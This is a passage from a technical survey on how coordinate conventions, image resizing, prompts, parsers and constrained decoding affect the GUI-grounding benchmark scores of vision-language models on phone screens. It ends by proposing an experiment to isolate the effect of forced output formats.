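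GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B split in this way on 8.0% of the 1,272 items in ScreenSpot-v2, which gives an uncertainty of about 1.6 points, close to the 1.5 that Yuan and colleagues obtained by resampling. If the two models disagreed equally often on the phone items, the uncertainty there would be about 2.5 points. A lead of 1.15 points on phones, or about six items, is well within that uncertainty.

Training with more seeds and testing on more items reduces both kinds of noise. The misjudged clicks are a bias, which remains however often one repeats the test. To correct for it, Yuan and colleagues add back the estimated share of a model's misses that were outcome-correct:

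corrected accuracy = box accuracy + (share of items missed × outcome-correct share of the misses)

For GTA1-7B, which missed 6.6% of the items, the judges found 8 outcome-correct clicks among the 30 they could decide. This gives a correction of 6.6 × 8/30, or about 1.8 points, which raises its score from 93.4% to 95.2%. UI-Venus-1.5-8B gains only about 0.6 points, so its lead over GTA1-7B shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7 points. The corrections are rough because there are so few cases per model. Three pairs of closely matched small models switch order after the correction, but in each pair the uncertainty is too large to tell which model is more accurate.

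On phones, by contrast, if about 1% of the misses would still produce the intended outcome, counting them as correct raises the score of a model at 95% by only 0.05 points, far less than the sampling uncertainty. Collecting more phone items would therefore improve comparisons between phone agents more than refining the scoring rule would.

### Where the real misses land

Most of the remaining misses are therefore genuine. The *ConClick* study examined 161,640 predictions by ten models, using a program that detects buttons, icons and text to find what lay under each wrong click. Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of the misses landed on another element, whereas random clicks outside the target would have done so about 23% to 39% of the time.

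Much of this evidence comes from desktop software, but one of the datasets, MMBench-GUI level 2, includes phone screens. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.7% on it, and nine-tenths of its errors landed on another element.

For an agent that acts on its predictions, whether a wrong tap hits another element matters more than how far it lands from the target. A tap on an empty background usually does nothing, and the agent can try again. But if the user wants to review an invoice and the agent taps "Pay now" instead of "Review details", it may start a payment. Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Among items that at least two of the ten models missed, two or more chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases, so a vote among several models would not reliably catch the error.

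Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified wrong answers more finely in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*. They call an answer "biased" if it lies outside the target box but within a set distance of it, "misleading" if it lies within that distance of another icon instead, and "confusion" if it is near no icon. They pasted icons at random places on Windows wallpapers, so that they knew every icon's position, and had two models with 2 billion parameters locate them. About 59% of the answers were correct, roughly 20% were biased, roughly 20% were misleading, and 1.4% were confusion.

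Tao and colleagues conclude that in a biased answer the model has recognised the right icon but aimed slightly off. The models' confidence fits this reading. Perplexity, which is 1 when a model gives each token it writes a probability of 1 and rises as those probabilities fall, averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.17 for biased ones and 1.30 for misleading ones. An agent might be able to use perplexity as a warning that it is about to tap the wrong icon. It would help much less with near misses, where perplexity is almost as low as for correct answers.

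But the procedure measures the distance to the target before it checks any other icon. A click that lands on a neighbouring icon still counts as biased if the target is close enough. On a crowded phone toolbar, this would make some wrong choices of icon look like aiming errors.

The same ambiguity affects ScreenSpot, where only the target has a box. ShowUI-2B, one of the two models, got 75.9% of ScreenSpot right, and another 8.6% of its answers were within 0.05 of the box, with the screen's width and height each scaled to 1. So more than a third of its misses were close by that standard. But on a phone screenshot 2400 pixels high, a vertical distance of 0.05 is 120 pixels, which is more than the height of the bell icon in the earlier example and enough to reach the next row of a menu.

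### How many misses a better description can fix

Some misses disappear when the model gets a fuller description of the target. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, using ScreenSpot-Pro, which covers professional desktop software, and a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained at Microsoft. They first gave the model the original instructions, then retried the failures in three further rounds with better descriptions.

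| What the model received | Items tried | Items solved |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 1,534 | 583 |
| A longer description by OpenAI's o4-mini | 951 | 292 |
| A description by o4-mini with the target box in view, corrected by experts | 659 | 236 |
| Up to seven more descriptions of the same kind | 423 | 88 |

In the 292 items in the second row, the model had mostly misinterpreted the instruction. In one example, the instruction contained the word "keyword", and the model clicked that word on the screen instead of its white input box. The model found the box once o4-mini described it as a white rectangle. On a web page, clicking the label might also have worked, but only executing the click would show whether it did. The gain in the third round came from correcting o4-mini's own mistakes, such as describing a button as being in its usual corner when it was in the middle of that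 window.

These rescues show that the model could find the element when someone described it well, but they overstate how much a planner would help in practice. In the last two rounds, the descriptions came from people and a model that already knew the answer, and the final round also allowed repeated attempts. Even the second round overstates the benefit, because it retried only the failures. Adding its 292 rescued items to the original 583 gives 57%, but the model scored 51.5% when o4-mini rewrote every instruction. The difference suggests that the longer descriptions made the model fail on roughly 85 items, about one in seven of those it had solved without them.

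After all four rounds, 335 items remained unsolved. In 117 of these, the target or its surroundings contained text in a language the model had not learned, such as Chinese. The training data was almost entirely English, so a model with broader training might well solve many of them. The other 218, about 23% of the original misses, included cells in large blank tables and regions that are hard to describe in words.

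*BAMI* (2026) also finds that missing knowledge accounts for few failures. It covers random parts of a screenshot, repeats the prediction many times and looks at where the answers cluster. Of the 50 errors it examined, it attributes about 14% to a lack of knowledge and 74% to biases in how the model searches the screen. Fifty errors are too few for precise shares, and the categories depend on the diagnostic method. Neither analysis can show how a change of wording would affect a model's overall score, because both start with the items it got wrong. Measuring that effect requires rewording every item, including those the model gets right.

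## How prompts and coordinate conventions change the score

A scoring program converts the model's text into a point on the screenshot before checking the tap. The conversion depends on the units of the coordinates, which vary between models and sometimes between prompts for the same model. If the program assumes the wrong units, it can mark a model wrong even when the model found the right icon. The prompt can also change the answer itself, for instance by asking for a box instead of a point or by telling the model to reason first.

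### How a model states a position

Most vision-language models write positions as ordinary text. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) gives the example "x=523, y=217". Many models generate these numbers one digit at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1000, an error of one in the first digit of a three-digit coordinate moves the tap by a tenth of the screen's width or height, which is 108 or 240 pixels on a 1080 by 2400 phone screenshot. The same error in the last digit moves it by about one or two pixels.

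*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) uses the fact that some digits in a coordinate matter more than others to estimate how confident a model is in a click. The method needs a fixed coordinate scale and a separate token for each digit. It may not help with pixel coordinates, where the value of the first digit depends on the screenshot's size.

Each coordinate convention amounts to an imaginary frame of width w and height h laid over the screenshot. If the screenshot is W pixels wide and H pixels high, the conversion is

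x in pixels = x × W / w

y in pixels = y × H / h

The table shows how different conventions express one tap on the bell icon from the earlier example.

| Convention | Frame | Tap at pixel (985, 161) | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the original image | 1080 × 2400 | (985, 161) | UI-TARS |
| Pixels of a resized image | 705 × 1567 | (643, 105) | Claude |
| 0 to 1 | 1 × 1 | (0.912, 0.067) | Kimi |
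| 0 to 1000 | 1000 × 1000 | (912, 67) | Qwen3-VL |
| 0 to 1000, vertical position first | 1000 × 1000 | (67, 912) | Gemini |

The same model can use different coordinate conventions in different setups. In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026), which ran five models on an emulated phone, Claude gave coordinates as fractions of the original screenshot's width and height. *CutVerse* (2026), a test of video and audio editing on desktop computers, describes two modes for Qwen3-VL, one using a scale from 0 to 999 and the other using pixels of the resized image. Ending the scale at 999 or 1000 makes little difference on a phone, at most about two pixels.

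Conventions also change between versions of a model. *LookAnything* (2026), a study of models that follow people's gaze in pictures, notes that models built on Qwen2.5 give coordinates in pixels, while the Qwen3 series uses a scale of 0 to 1000. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the new scale handles images of different sizes and shapes better and makes the coordinates easier to use afterwards. An agent upgraded from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL will misplace most of its taps if it keeps the old coordinate conversion.

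### Resizing before the model sees the image

Pixel coordinates are useful only if the program interprets them relative to the correct image. Services shrink large screenshots, so a model may output coordinates for a resized image that the agent's developer never saw. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives the limits for the Claude 4.6 models as 1568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total.

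A 1080 by 2400 screenshot exceeds both limits. Shrinking its longer side to about 1568 pixels leaves a width of about 705, which matches the frame *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used for Claude's answers on Android. In that frame, the centre of the bell is near (640, 104). If a program applies those coordinates to the original screenshot, the tap lands 290 pixels left of the bell's box.

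The shrunken size can be hard to predict because Anthropic limits the number of 28-pixel squares in an image as well as the length of its sides. The limit on squares usually determines the final size, except for elongated images such as tall phone screenshots. For example, a scanned page of 1075 by 1520 pixels has no side over 1568, but Claude receives it at 924 by 1307. Anthropic says overlooking the limit on squares is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates.

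Claude then pads the image on the right and at the bottom to a multiple of 28 pixels, which would widen a phone screenshot from 705 to 728 pixels. Padding leaves the origin in place, but dividing by the padded width instead of the true one would shift a tap on the bell about 31 pixels to the left. That tap would still hit the bell, though it could miss a narrower icon. Anthropic recommends shrinking the screenshot before sending it and asking explicitly for pixel coordinates, so that the answer refers to an image of known size.

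### What a wrong conversion looks like

The bell's target box is [930, 110, 1030, 210]. A model that answers (912, 67) on the 0 to 1000 scale has found it:

x in pixels = 912 × 1080 / 1000 ≈ 985

y in pixels = 67 × 2400 / 1000 ≈ 161

A scorer that treats the numbers as pixels puts the tap at (912, 67), above and to the left of the box, and records a miss. A scorer that treats the first number as the vertical position puts the tap at (72, 2189), near the bottom left corner. The screenshot and the model's output are the same in all three cases.

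Misreading coordinates on a 0 to 1000 scale as pixels is easy to mistake for poor aim. On a screen 1080 pixels wide, the horizontal error never exceeds 80 pixels, and the vertical error is small near the top. A tap misplaced this way near the top would count as a near miss under the distance rule that Tao and colleagues applied to ShowUI's errors on ScreenSpot. The error is obvious lower on the screen. A button 2300 pixels down has a vertical position of 958 on the 0 to 1000 scale, and reading that number as pixels puts the tap more than 1,300 pixels too high.

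Software that infers the units can hide the problem. The desktop agent in *OpenGCUA* (2026) is supposed to give positions from 0 to 1000. Without reporting an error, the software treats both numbers as pixels if either exceeds 1000, and as fractions if neither exceeds 1. An agent that outputs (1, 1) for the top left corner therefore clicks the bottom right corner. On a phone, the same rule would correctly interpret pixel coordinates for a button near the bottom, because the vertical position is above 1000, but it would turn a correct pixel answer of (985, 161) for the bell into a miss at (1064, 386).

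Some published comparisons may include scores based on misread coordinates. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test on medical software, lists SeeClick among the models whose coordinates it divides by 1000. But Cheng and colleagues trained SeeClick to answer with fractions such as (0.49, 0.40). If SeeClick answered that way in this test, the division would put all its clicks in the top left corner.

*Think Before You Locate* (2026) measured the effect of the units by scoring the same answers twice. The questions asked for boxes on medical images but did not specify a scale. Qwen3.5-9B, answering without reasoning, scored about 1% when its answers were read as pixels and 13% when they were read as positions from 0 to 1000. The model was poor at the task either way, but the pixel score alone would have suggested that it had no ability.

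A larger gap appears on ScreenSpot-v2. In *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11.7% when it gave coordinates directly and 95.2% when they laid a numbered grid over the screenshot, asked which cells contained the target, and repeated the question on an enlarged crop. They conclude that general-purpose models can locate screen elements better than their direct coordinate answers suggest, and that searching in two stages makes the task easier.

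Mismatched units could explain much of the same gap, although the study doesn't test this. Cell numbers mean the same thing whatever coordinate scale a model uses. With two other visual aids in the study, coordinate labels and a ruled grid, Gemini still had to answer in coordinates, and its score rose only to 18.8% and 21.9%. The prompts for these aids gave (100, 100) as an example answer in (x, y) order, whereas *LookAnything* had to swap the two axes in Gemini's answers.

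Gemini 3.1 Pro hit 97.9% of the targets on 970 Android screenshots when Wang and colleagues converted its answers from a 1000 by 1000 frame. This score isn't directly comparable with the direct score of 12% in the study by Li and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues used a different test and a prompt that described the target more fully. The 12% also appears to rest on a small sample, since the results for each platform fit 15 hits in 128 items. Even so, such a low score from a model that does this well elsewhere is a reason to check the conversion first.

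Some evidence for their explanation doesn't depend on units. In open models, the researchers could see which point in the image received the most attention while the model processed the instruction. For Gemma-3-12B, this point fell inside the target box on 27.6% of ScreenSpot-v2 items, compared with 7.9% for the coordinates the model wrote. The 27.6% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer of the network for this measurement.

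### Which scale is easier to learn

Answers in different coordinate conventions can be compared if they are converted correctly, but a model may still learn one convention more easily than another. Hugging Face's *Smol2Operator* (2025) tested this with SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model that could not do grounding at all. It trained the model on 400,000 examples with each of two conventions and three image sizes, then measured click accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2.

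| Image size | Trained on 0 to 1 | Trained on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 384 pixels | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| 768 pixels | 32.3% | 2.7% |
| 1152 pixels | 33.7% | 4.3% |

The choice of coordinate scale mattered far more than image size. Hugging Face points out that a pixel position becomes wrong when the model resizes the picture, whereas a fraction stays valid. Pixels can still work, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers in pixels and scores about 88% on the same test. Hugging Face acknowledges that the better choice may depend on what a model learned earlier, and its experiment did not include the 0 to 1000 scale.

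At Microsoft, Zhang and colleagues chose coordinates from 0 to 1000 for their Phi-Ground models because the range is the same for every screen. They multiplied fractional coordinates by 1000 because the leading "0." carries no information. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* reports that models still become less accurate on screens with higher resolutions than those in their training data. Its remedy is to give the model markers with known coordinates, like grid lines on a map, so that it can adjust a nearby position instead of calculating a position from scratch.

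Rounding adds little error on a phone if the scale is fine enough. On the 1080 by 2400 screenshot, a step on the 0 to 1000 scale is about 1 pixel across and 2.4 pixels down. Fractions with two decimals, as in SeeClick's example, have steps of about 11 and 24 pixels, so rounding alone could put an answer 12 pixels too high or too low. That would not affect a tap on the bell, but it could make a tap miss a thin slider.

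### One prompt for every model, or one for each

Evaluators can ask every model for the same output format or use the prompt each model's developer intended. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu et al., 2025) used five different prompts for seven models when replicating results on ScreenSpot-Pro. Most of the prompts asked for a point, but the one for MiMo-VL asked for a box and turned reasoning off. None of them gave a coordinate scale or the image size, so whoever wrote the code to convert the outputs had to know which coordinate convention each model used.

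A shared prompt is simple and gives each model the same information. It also suits a developer who wants to swap models in an existing agent without rewriting the agent. But it tests both whether a model can find an element and whether it can adapt to an unfamiliar request. UI-TARS, which was trained heavily on GUI data, follows other instructions relatively poorly, according to Zhang and colleagues. They had to ask it for a confidence estimate in a separate turn after it had answered.

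Even the order of the instruction and the screenshot in the prompt may favour some models. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) uses one prompt for all the models that answer with points, and it places the instruction after the screenshot. UI-Venus, which answers with a box, gets its own prompt. Microsoft reports that giving the instruction first improves grounding, because the model can then use it while processing the image. A model trained with the instruction first could therefore lose accuracy under the shared prompt.

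Native prompts avoid these handicaps but make the test conditions less equal. *PixelOne* (2026) ran recent models with their released prompts and parsers, which had different limits on image size. A native setup can also include reasoning or zooming. For GUI-Actor, a model that selects image patches instead of writing coordinates, *MedSPOT* even accepted clicks up to 14 pixels outside the target box. That margin would enlarge the accepted area for the bell icon by 64%.

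Native prompts with a checked coordinate conversion are better for comparing how well models locate elements, because a model's score shouldn't depend on whether the evaluator chose the format it was trained on. The extra tolerance is harder to justify, since a real phone won't extend a button by 14 pixels. A developer who can't change the agent's prompt needs the score from that prompt, and it is useful to know if that score differs greatly from the native one.

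Papers often report scores without enough detail to tell which approach they used. *MAI-UI* (2026), which tried to reproduce the grounding scores of several commercial models, criticizes technical reports for rarely giving the coordinate system, image resolution or prompt, or saying whether the model had a zoom tool. Some tables also combine scores from different procedures. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), for example, ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B with its official instructions but copied the other models' scores from the ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard.

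### Boxes, points and reasoning first

Asking for a box instead of a point doubles the number of coordinates a model has to write. If it places the left edge 30 pixels too far left and the right edge 30 pixels too far right, the errors cancel and the centre of the box does not move. If only one edge is wrong, the centre moves by half the error. Which format gives better taps therefore depends on the model's typical errors and its training. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) has separate prompts for points and boxes, both using coordinates from 0 to 1 with three decimals.

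Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, compared boxes and points on ScreenSpot's phone items and tested whether reasoning before answering helped. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and GPT-4o without it for reference. They asked each model for a box as proportions of the screen, a box in pixels, and a centre point as proportions of the screen.

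| Answer format | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional box | Gemini | 50.2% | 21.5% |
| Proportional box | Claude | 27.5% | 11.4% |
| Proportional box | GPT-4o | 33.5% | – |
| Pixel box | Gemini | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Pixel box | Claude | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Pixel box | GPT-4o | 4.4% | – |
| Proportional centre point | Gemini | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| Proportional centre point | Claude | 6.4% | 15.0% |
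| Proportional centre point | GPT-4o | 27.7% | – |

With centre points, reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy by 29.7 points and raised Claude's by 8.6. With proportional boxes, it lowered accuracy for both. Reasoning also lengthened answers from an average of 38 tokens to 239. The researchers read the reasoning and found misinterpreted screen details and final answers that didn't match the reasoning before them.

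The units had an even larger effect. Without reasoning, all three models lost between 25 and 35 points when they had to give a box in pixels instead of proportions. The units may also explain part of the apparent effect of reasoning. The study's example of a proportional box uses numbers from 0 to 1, but its example of a proportional centre point is [255, 370]. A model could reasonably have answered on either scale, so reasoning may have raised Claude's centre-point score by making its choice of units more consistent. Even with that gain, Claude scored lower than it had with a proportional box and no reasoning.

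The reasoning version of Gemini was also a separate release, whereas the Claude comparison used one model with reasoning switched on or off. The results are now mainly of historical interest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit 96.5% of targets in the Android test by Wang and colleagues.

*Think Before You Locate* hints that reasoning can change the units a model uses for coordinates. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.6% when the study read its answers as pixels and 8.2% when it read them on a 0 to 1000 scale. In a separate run with reasoning, both readings gave scores of about 4.5%. The model could have used pixels for some questions and the 0 to 1000 scale for others, in which case neither reading would give it full credit. The two runs may also have differed in their prompts, so reasoning is only one possible cause.

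More recent evidence suggests that the value of reasoning depends on the instruction. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 billion parameters on web pages. Reasoning lowered scores when the instruction named the target directly, but it helped Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS-1.5 with relational instructions, such as "the button above Email". For UI-TARS-1.5, the published averages imply that reasoning lowered the score by about 4 points on direct instructions and raised it by about 11 on relational ones. A plausible reason is that a relational instruction requires the model to find the other element first, and writing down that step helps.

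GTA1 did worse on both kinds of instruction when prompted to reason. Its accuracy on relational instructions fell from about 68% to 63%. Its final training rewarded accurate clicks and had it output only coordinates, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the reward or the output format caused the drop. GTA1 also has no reasoning prompt of its own, so they adapted one from UI-TARS-1.5, and the unfamiliar prompt may explain part of the drop.

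Models can also be trained on written reasoning, rather than only prompted for it at test time. After its experiments with coordinates, Hugging Face trained SmolVLM2 further and reached 41% on ScreenSpot-v2. It then trained the model on examples that included reasoning, and the score rose to 62%. The company credits the reasoning, but the model also received more training on new data, and the company did not run a comparison without the reasoning.

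## How forced output formats change the score

An agent's software can carry out a tap only if it can find the coordinates in the model's reply. A person could act on "The bell is near the top right corner, at about 912 across and 67 down," but the software usually needs something like {"x": 912, "y": 67}, which is written in JSON, a standard text format that labels each value. A model that finds the bell but writes its position in an unexpected form can score the same as a model that can't find it.

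### Asking, extracting and enforcing

Developers have three ways to get coordinates in a readable form, and they often combine them. The simplest is to ask for the format in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' *GUIGuard-Bench* uses an Android grounding prompt that specifies strict JSON with an x and a y and no commentary, but a model can still add a sentence.

Another way is to let the model reply in any format and use a parser to extract the numbers. This tolerates untidy replies, but the parser may extract the wrong numbers if the reply contains others besides the answer.

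The strictest way to force a format is constrained decoding, in which the software running the model blocks any token that would break the format at each step of generation. The format comes from a schema, which lists the fields and their allowed values, or from a tool definition, which does much the same for an action such as "tap" and its arguments. H Company, which develops models for GUI agents, enforces a schema in the example code for its Holo3 models. The reply must contain two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 1000. The code also includes the schema in the prompt.

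### Constrained decoding on a single tap

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and picking one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. As Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define it, forbidden tokens get zero and the others keep their relative sizes:

new probability of token t = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens), if t is allowed, and 0 otherwise

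The table shows the tap on the bell step by step under a schema like H Company's, assuming one token per digit, fixed spacing and software that enforces the upper limit of 1000.

| Written so far | Allowed next | Model picks |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | { | { |
| {"x": | any digit | 9 |
| {"x": 9 | a digit or a comma | 1 |
| {"x": 91 | a digit or a comma | 2 |
| {"x": 912 | a comma, since 9120 is too large | , |
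| {"x": 912, "y": | any digit | 6 |
| {"x": 912, "y": 6 | a digit or } | 7 |
| {"x": 912, "y": 67 | a digit or } | } |

The schema fixes the brackets and field names, and the model generates the digits. *SpecGUI* (2026), a method for speeding up GUI agents, relies on the same division. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), which applies constrained decoding to robot actions, notes that the constraint doesn't change the ranking among valid tokens. The schema therefore guarantees that a tap can be parsed, but the tap may still be in the wrong place. For example, {"x": 67, "y": 912} is valid even if the target is near the opposite corner of the phone.

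Constrained decoding should change nothing when the model always takes the most probable token and its free reply would already have fitted the format. The constraint then blocks only tokens the model would not have chosen. With the same prompt and parser, enforcing the format can therefore change click accuracy by no more than the share of replies that would otherwise have broken the format.

Forcing the format can cause odd errors in replies that would otherwise break it, because the software checks one token at a time. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting its answer with 0, to write the fraction 0.912, and a 40% chance of starting with 9, to write 912. The schema allows both digits, so the model picks the more likely 0. The schema then blocks the decimal point, and x becomes 0, at the left edge of the screen. If the software could compare whole answers, it would reject the fraction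 and choose 912. Lee and colleagues explain that sampling exactly from the whole valid answers is intractable, so practical methods only approximate it.

Pixel answers can also fail. If the model tries to write 2300 for a button near the bottom of the screen, the limit of 1000 blocks the last digit. The program then converts the remaining 230 to a point 552 pixels from the top.

### A schema with no way to decline

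H Company's schema has no value for "this element is not on the screen". If the user asks for a bell that the app doesn't have, the model must still produce two numbers, and the agent will tap something. The prompt in *GUIGuard-Bench* doesn't include such an answer either, but there the model can ignore the instructions and write a sentence instead.

Constrained decoding can also hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose that after `{"x":` the model gives a probability of 0.50 to "null", meaning there is nothing to tap, 0.45 to the digit 9 and 0.05 to other digits. Blocking "null" raises the probability of 9 to 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. A confidence estimate based on the new probabilities would rate the tap as fairly likely to be correct, although "null" was originally the most likely output.

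Adding a "not present" option may not be enough to stop a model from picking a location when the target is absent. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted small models to a list of tool names plus special entries such as "None". On one test, the reliability score of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the restriction pushed it towards naming a tool when none was suitable. On another test, the same kind of restriction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% by removing format errors. Grounding tests in which every target is present can measure the gain from fewer format errors, but not the harm from wrong answers when the target is absent.

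### Parser rules are part of the test

Without constrained decoding, a model's score depends on which replies the parser accepts as answers. In EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, the ScreenSpot-Pro prompt specifies a point on a scale from 0 to 1 and requires the reply to end with a line such as "Answer: [0.17, 0.07]". If the model doesn't follow this format, the parser accepts unambiguous notation, such as a bracketed pair, elsewhere in the reply. It accepts looser forms only on the answer line, because numbers in a model's reasoning often describe the layout rather than the tap. A reply that reaches the length limit before its answer line scores zero, so a low limit penalises models that write long explanations.

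EvalScope also guesses the scale from the size of the numbers. It reads values up to 1 as fractions, values up to 1000 as thousandths and larger values as pixels. This can misread pixel answers for targets near the top left, where coordinates are small on a screen of any width. According to the documentation, the parser will recognise pixel answers because every screenshot is at least 1920 pixels wide. In the documentation's own sample item, though, the target's centre is at about pixel (667, 79) on a screenshot 3840 pixels wide. A model that follows the prompt avoids the problem, but if one gave that pixel answer, the parser would read 667 as thousandths and place the click almost 1,900 pixels too far right.

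*Ponder & Press* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a more permissive parser to score general-purpose models on ScreenSpot. The parser takes the first match in the reply, so if a reply gives a neighbouring icon's coordinates before the answer, it scores the neighbour's coordinates. Brackets are optional, so even "1,080 pixels wide" would produce the point (1, 80). If nothing matches, the parser substitutes (0.5, 0.5), the centre of the screen.

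Substituting the centre point rarely produces a correct answer by chance. In the same study, always choosing the centre found the right element on only 0.6% to 1.6% of steps in a web test. But the substitution makes a reply with no coordinates look like a bad tap. Fewer than 5% of replies failed to match the pattern, too few to change the study's main comparison, in which GPT-4o scored 18.1% and the specialised model 74.9%. Today's best models on ScreenSpot-v2 are typically about one point apart, so a 5% failure rate could determine their ranking.

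*MedSPOT*, the test on medical software, removes a model's reasoning before searching for coordinates and records a failed search as "No Prediction". These rules are sensible, but only UI-TARS gets a second attempt, with some randomness, when its first reply is unreadable. As with SeeClick, Qwen3-VL's units are unclear, because one table lists its answers as pixels and another shows the parser dividing them by 1000.

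### Counting unreadable replies separately

Click accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that taps the wrong places from one that writes replies the scorer can't parse.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 450 | 450 |
| Wrong locations | 50 | 10 |
| Unreadable replies | 0 | 40 |
| Click accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Hits among readable replies | 90.0% | 97.8% |

Model A needs to get better at finding elements, whereas Model B may only need a different prompt or parser. The 97.8% could be too optimistic, since a model may give rambling replies most often on the hardest items. Click accuracy over all 500 items should remain the main score, because otherwise a model could improve its result by giving unreadable replies to difficult items.

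Constrained decoding would turn Model B's 40 unreadable replies into taps. If 25 of those taps hit the target, accuracy would rise to 95%, but wrong taps would also rise, from 10 to 25. For a phone agent, the extra wrong taps could matter more than the higher accuracy, because software can detect an unreadable reply and ask again, but it will carry out a readable wrong tap.

Even strong models produce format failures. The blog post *better models worse tools* describes a coding tool that rejected edits from Claude Opus 4.8 because the model had invented field names, although the edits were usually correct. Older Claude models didn't have this problem. Some grounding evaluations already separate format failures from accuracy scores. Cua's program for running ScreenSpot-Pro reports a failure rate beside accuracy, and *GroundAnything* marks several models "N/A" on its object-pointing tests because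 they could not follow the required protocol.

### What text tasks suggest

Most research on whether a required format makes the answers themselves worse uses text tasks, and the results conflict. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three models. Asking for JSON changed scores by anywhere from a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one model's score from 0% to 75% but cut another's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%.

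*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) is the text experiment most relevant to phones because it tested models small enough to run on a device. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. With JSON requested only in the prompt, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with 48.0% when the schema was enforced. All the replies were valid JSON in both cases. Of the 104 incorrect entries under the schema, 102 had only the meeting's length wrong, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

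The result is worrying for grounding, where a bad tap is a valid reply with a wrong number in it. It is also puzzling, because the model's free replies were already valid. Blocking invalid tokens should have changed little if the model was taking the most probable token each time. The software may have imposed something extra, such as a particular spacing or order of fields, or the two runs may have differed in another setting. Ray did not isolate the cause. The effect also varied by model. SmolLM2, another small model, became more accurate on a separate set of tasks when the schema was enforced.

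Letting a model work out the answer before its output format is enforced seems to help. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters reasoned freely about a word puzzle before writing the answer in a fixed format. Enforcing the format at the answer step raised average accuracy for all six models by 1 to 6 points.

### When the schema blocks the tool call

Many agents issue a tap as a tool call, and enforcing a schema on the rest of the reply can block that call. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (June 2026), which has a similar title to Ray's paper, Li, Zhang and Lv gave seven models a trade enquiry about LED lights and two search tools. They ran each model five times with the tools alone, five with the tools and an enforced JSON schema, and five with the schema alone. With the tools alone, every model called them in every run. When the schema was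 added, the six open-weight models never called them, while GPT-5.4-mini still did in every run.

The researchers traced the problem to the software that ran the Qwen models. These models begin a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, but the schema requires replies to begin with a curly bracket, so the software blocked the tag. Neither explicit orders to use the tools nor further training helped, because the software applies the block after the model has computed its probabilities. Running the model twice, first with the tools and then with the schema, restored the calls. Some serving software offers another solution, such as the setting in NVIDIA's Dynamo that allows tool calls alongside structured output.

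This study measured whether models used tools, not whether they could locate anything on a screen. Its main comparison repeated a single task, although more than 200 further queries to one of the models gave the same result. In a grounding test, a model could score 0% however well it finds icons if the evaluator defines the tap as a tool but enforces a schema that excludes tool calls.

### The experiment that is missing

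No published study appears to have varied only the output constraint while keeping the model and the grounding test items fixed. *Seg2Click* trains a model to mark pixels instead of writing coordinates, so the model changes along with the output.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MobiInfer*, come closest to isolating the effect of a forced output format. They ran phone agents with 2 and 4 billion parameters on three Android phones and sped them up partly by limiting which tokens the models could use at each stage of a reply. Overall task success barely changed, from 58.1% to 57.7%. They also compared outputs with and without the limits on identical screenshots. But the limits combined a schema with a much smaller vocabulary, so the comparison can't separate the schema's effect from the vocabulary's. The agents also kept their usual action format, and a schema should have little effect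 on a model that already follows it.

A direct test would be cheap. It could use those two agents and a general-purpose model such as Qwen3-VL-8B, with the same screenshots, image size and serving software throughout. Each model would answer every item under four conditions:

1. its own prompt and format, with free decoding
2. a prompt that asks for JSON, with free decoding
3. the same JSON prompt, with the schema enforced
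4. the same as condition 3, but with a "not present" option in both the prompt and the schema

Each model should use the coordinate scale it learned and always take the most probable token. Comparing conditions 1 and 2 would measure how much asking for an unfamiliar format lowers the score, and comparing 2 and 3 would measure how much enforcing that format lowers it. Condition 4 would need extra items without a target. The results should list hits, wrong locations, unreadable replies and refusals separately.

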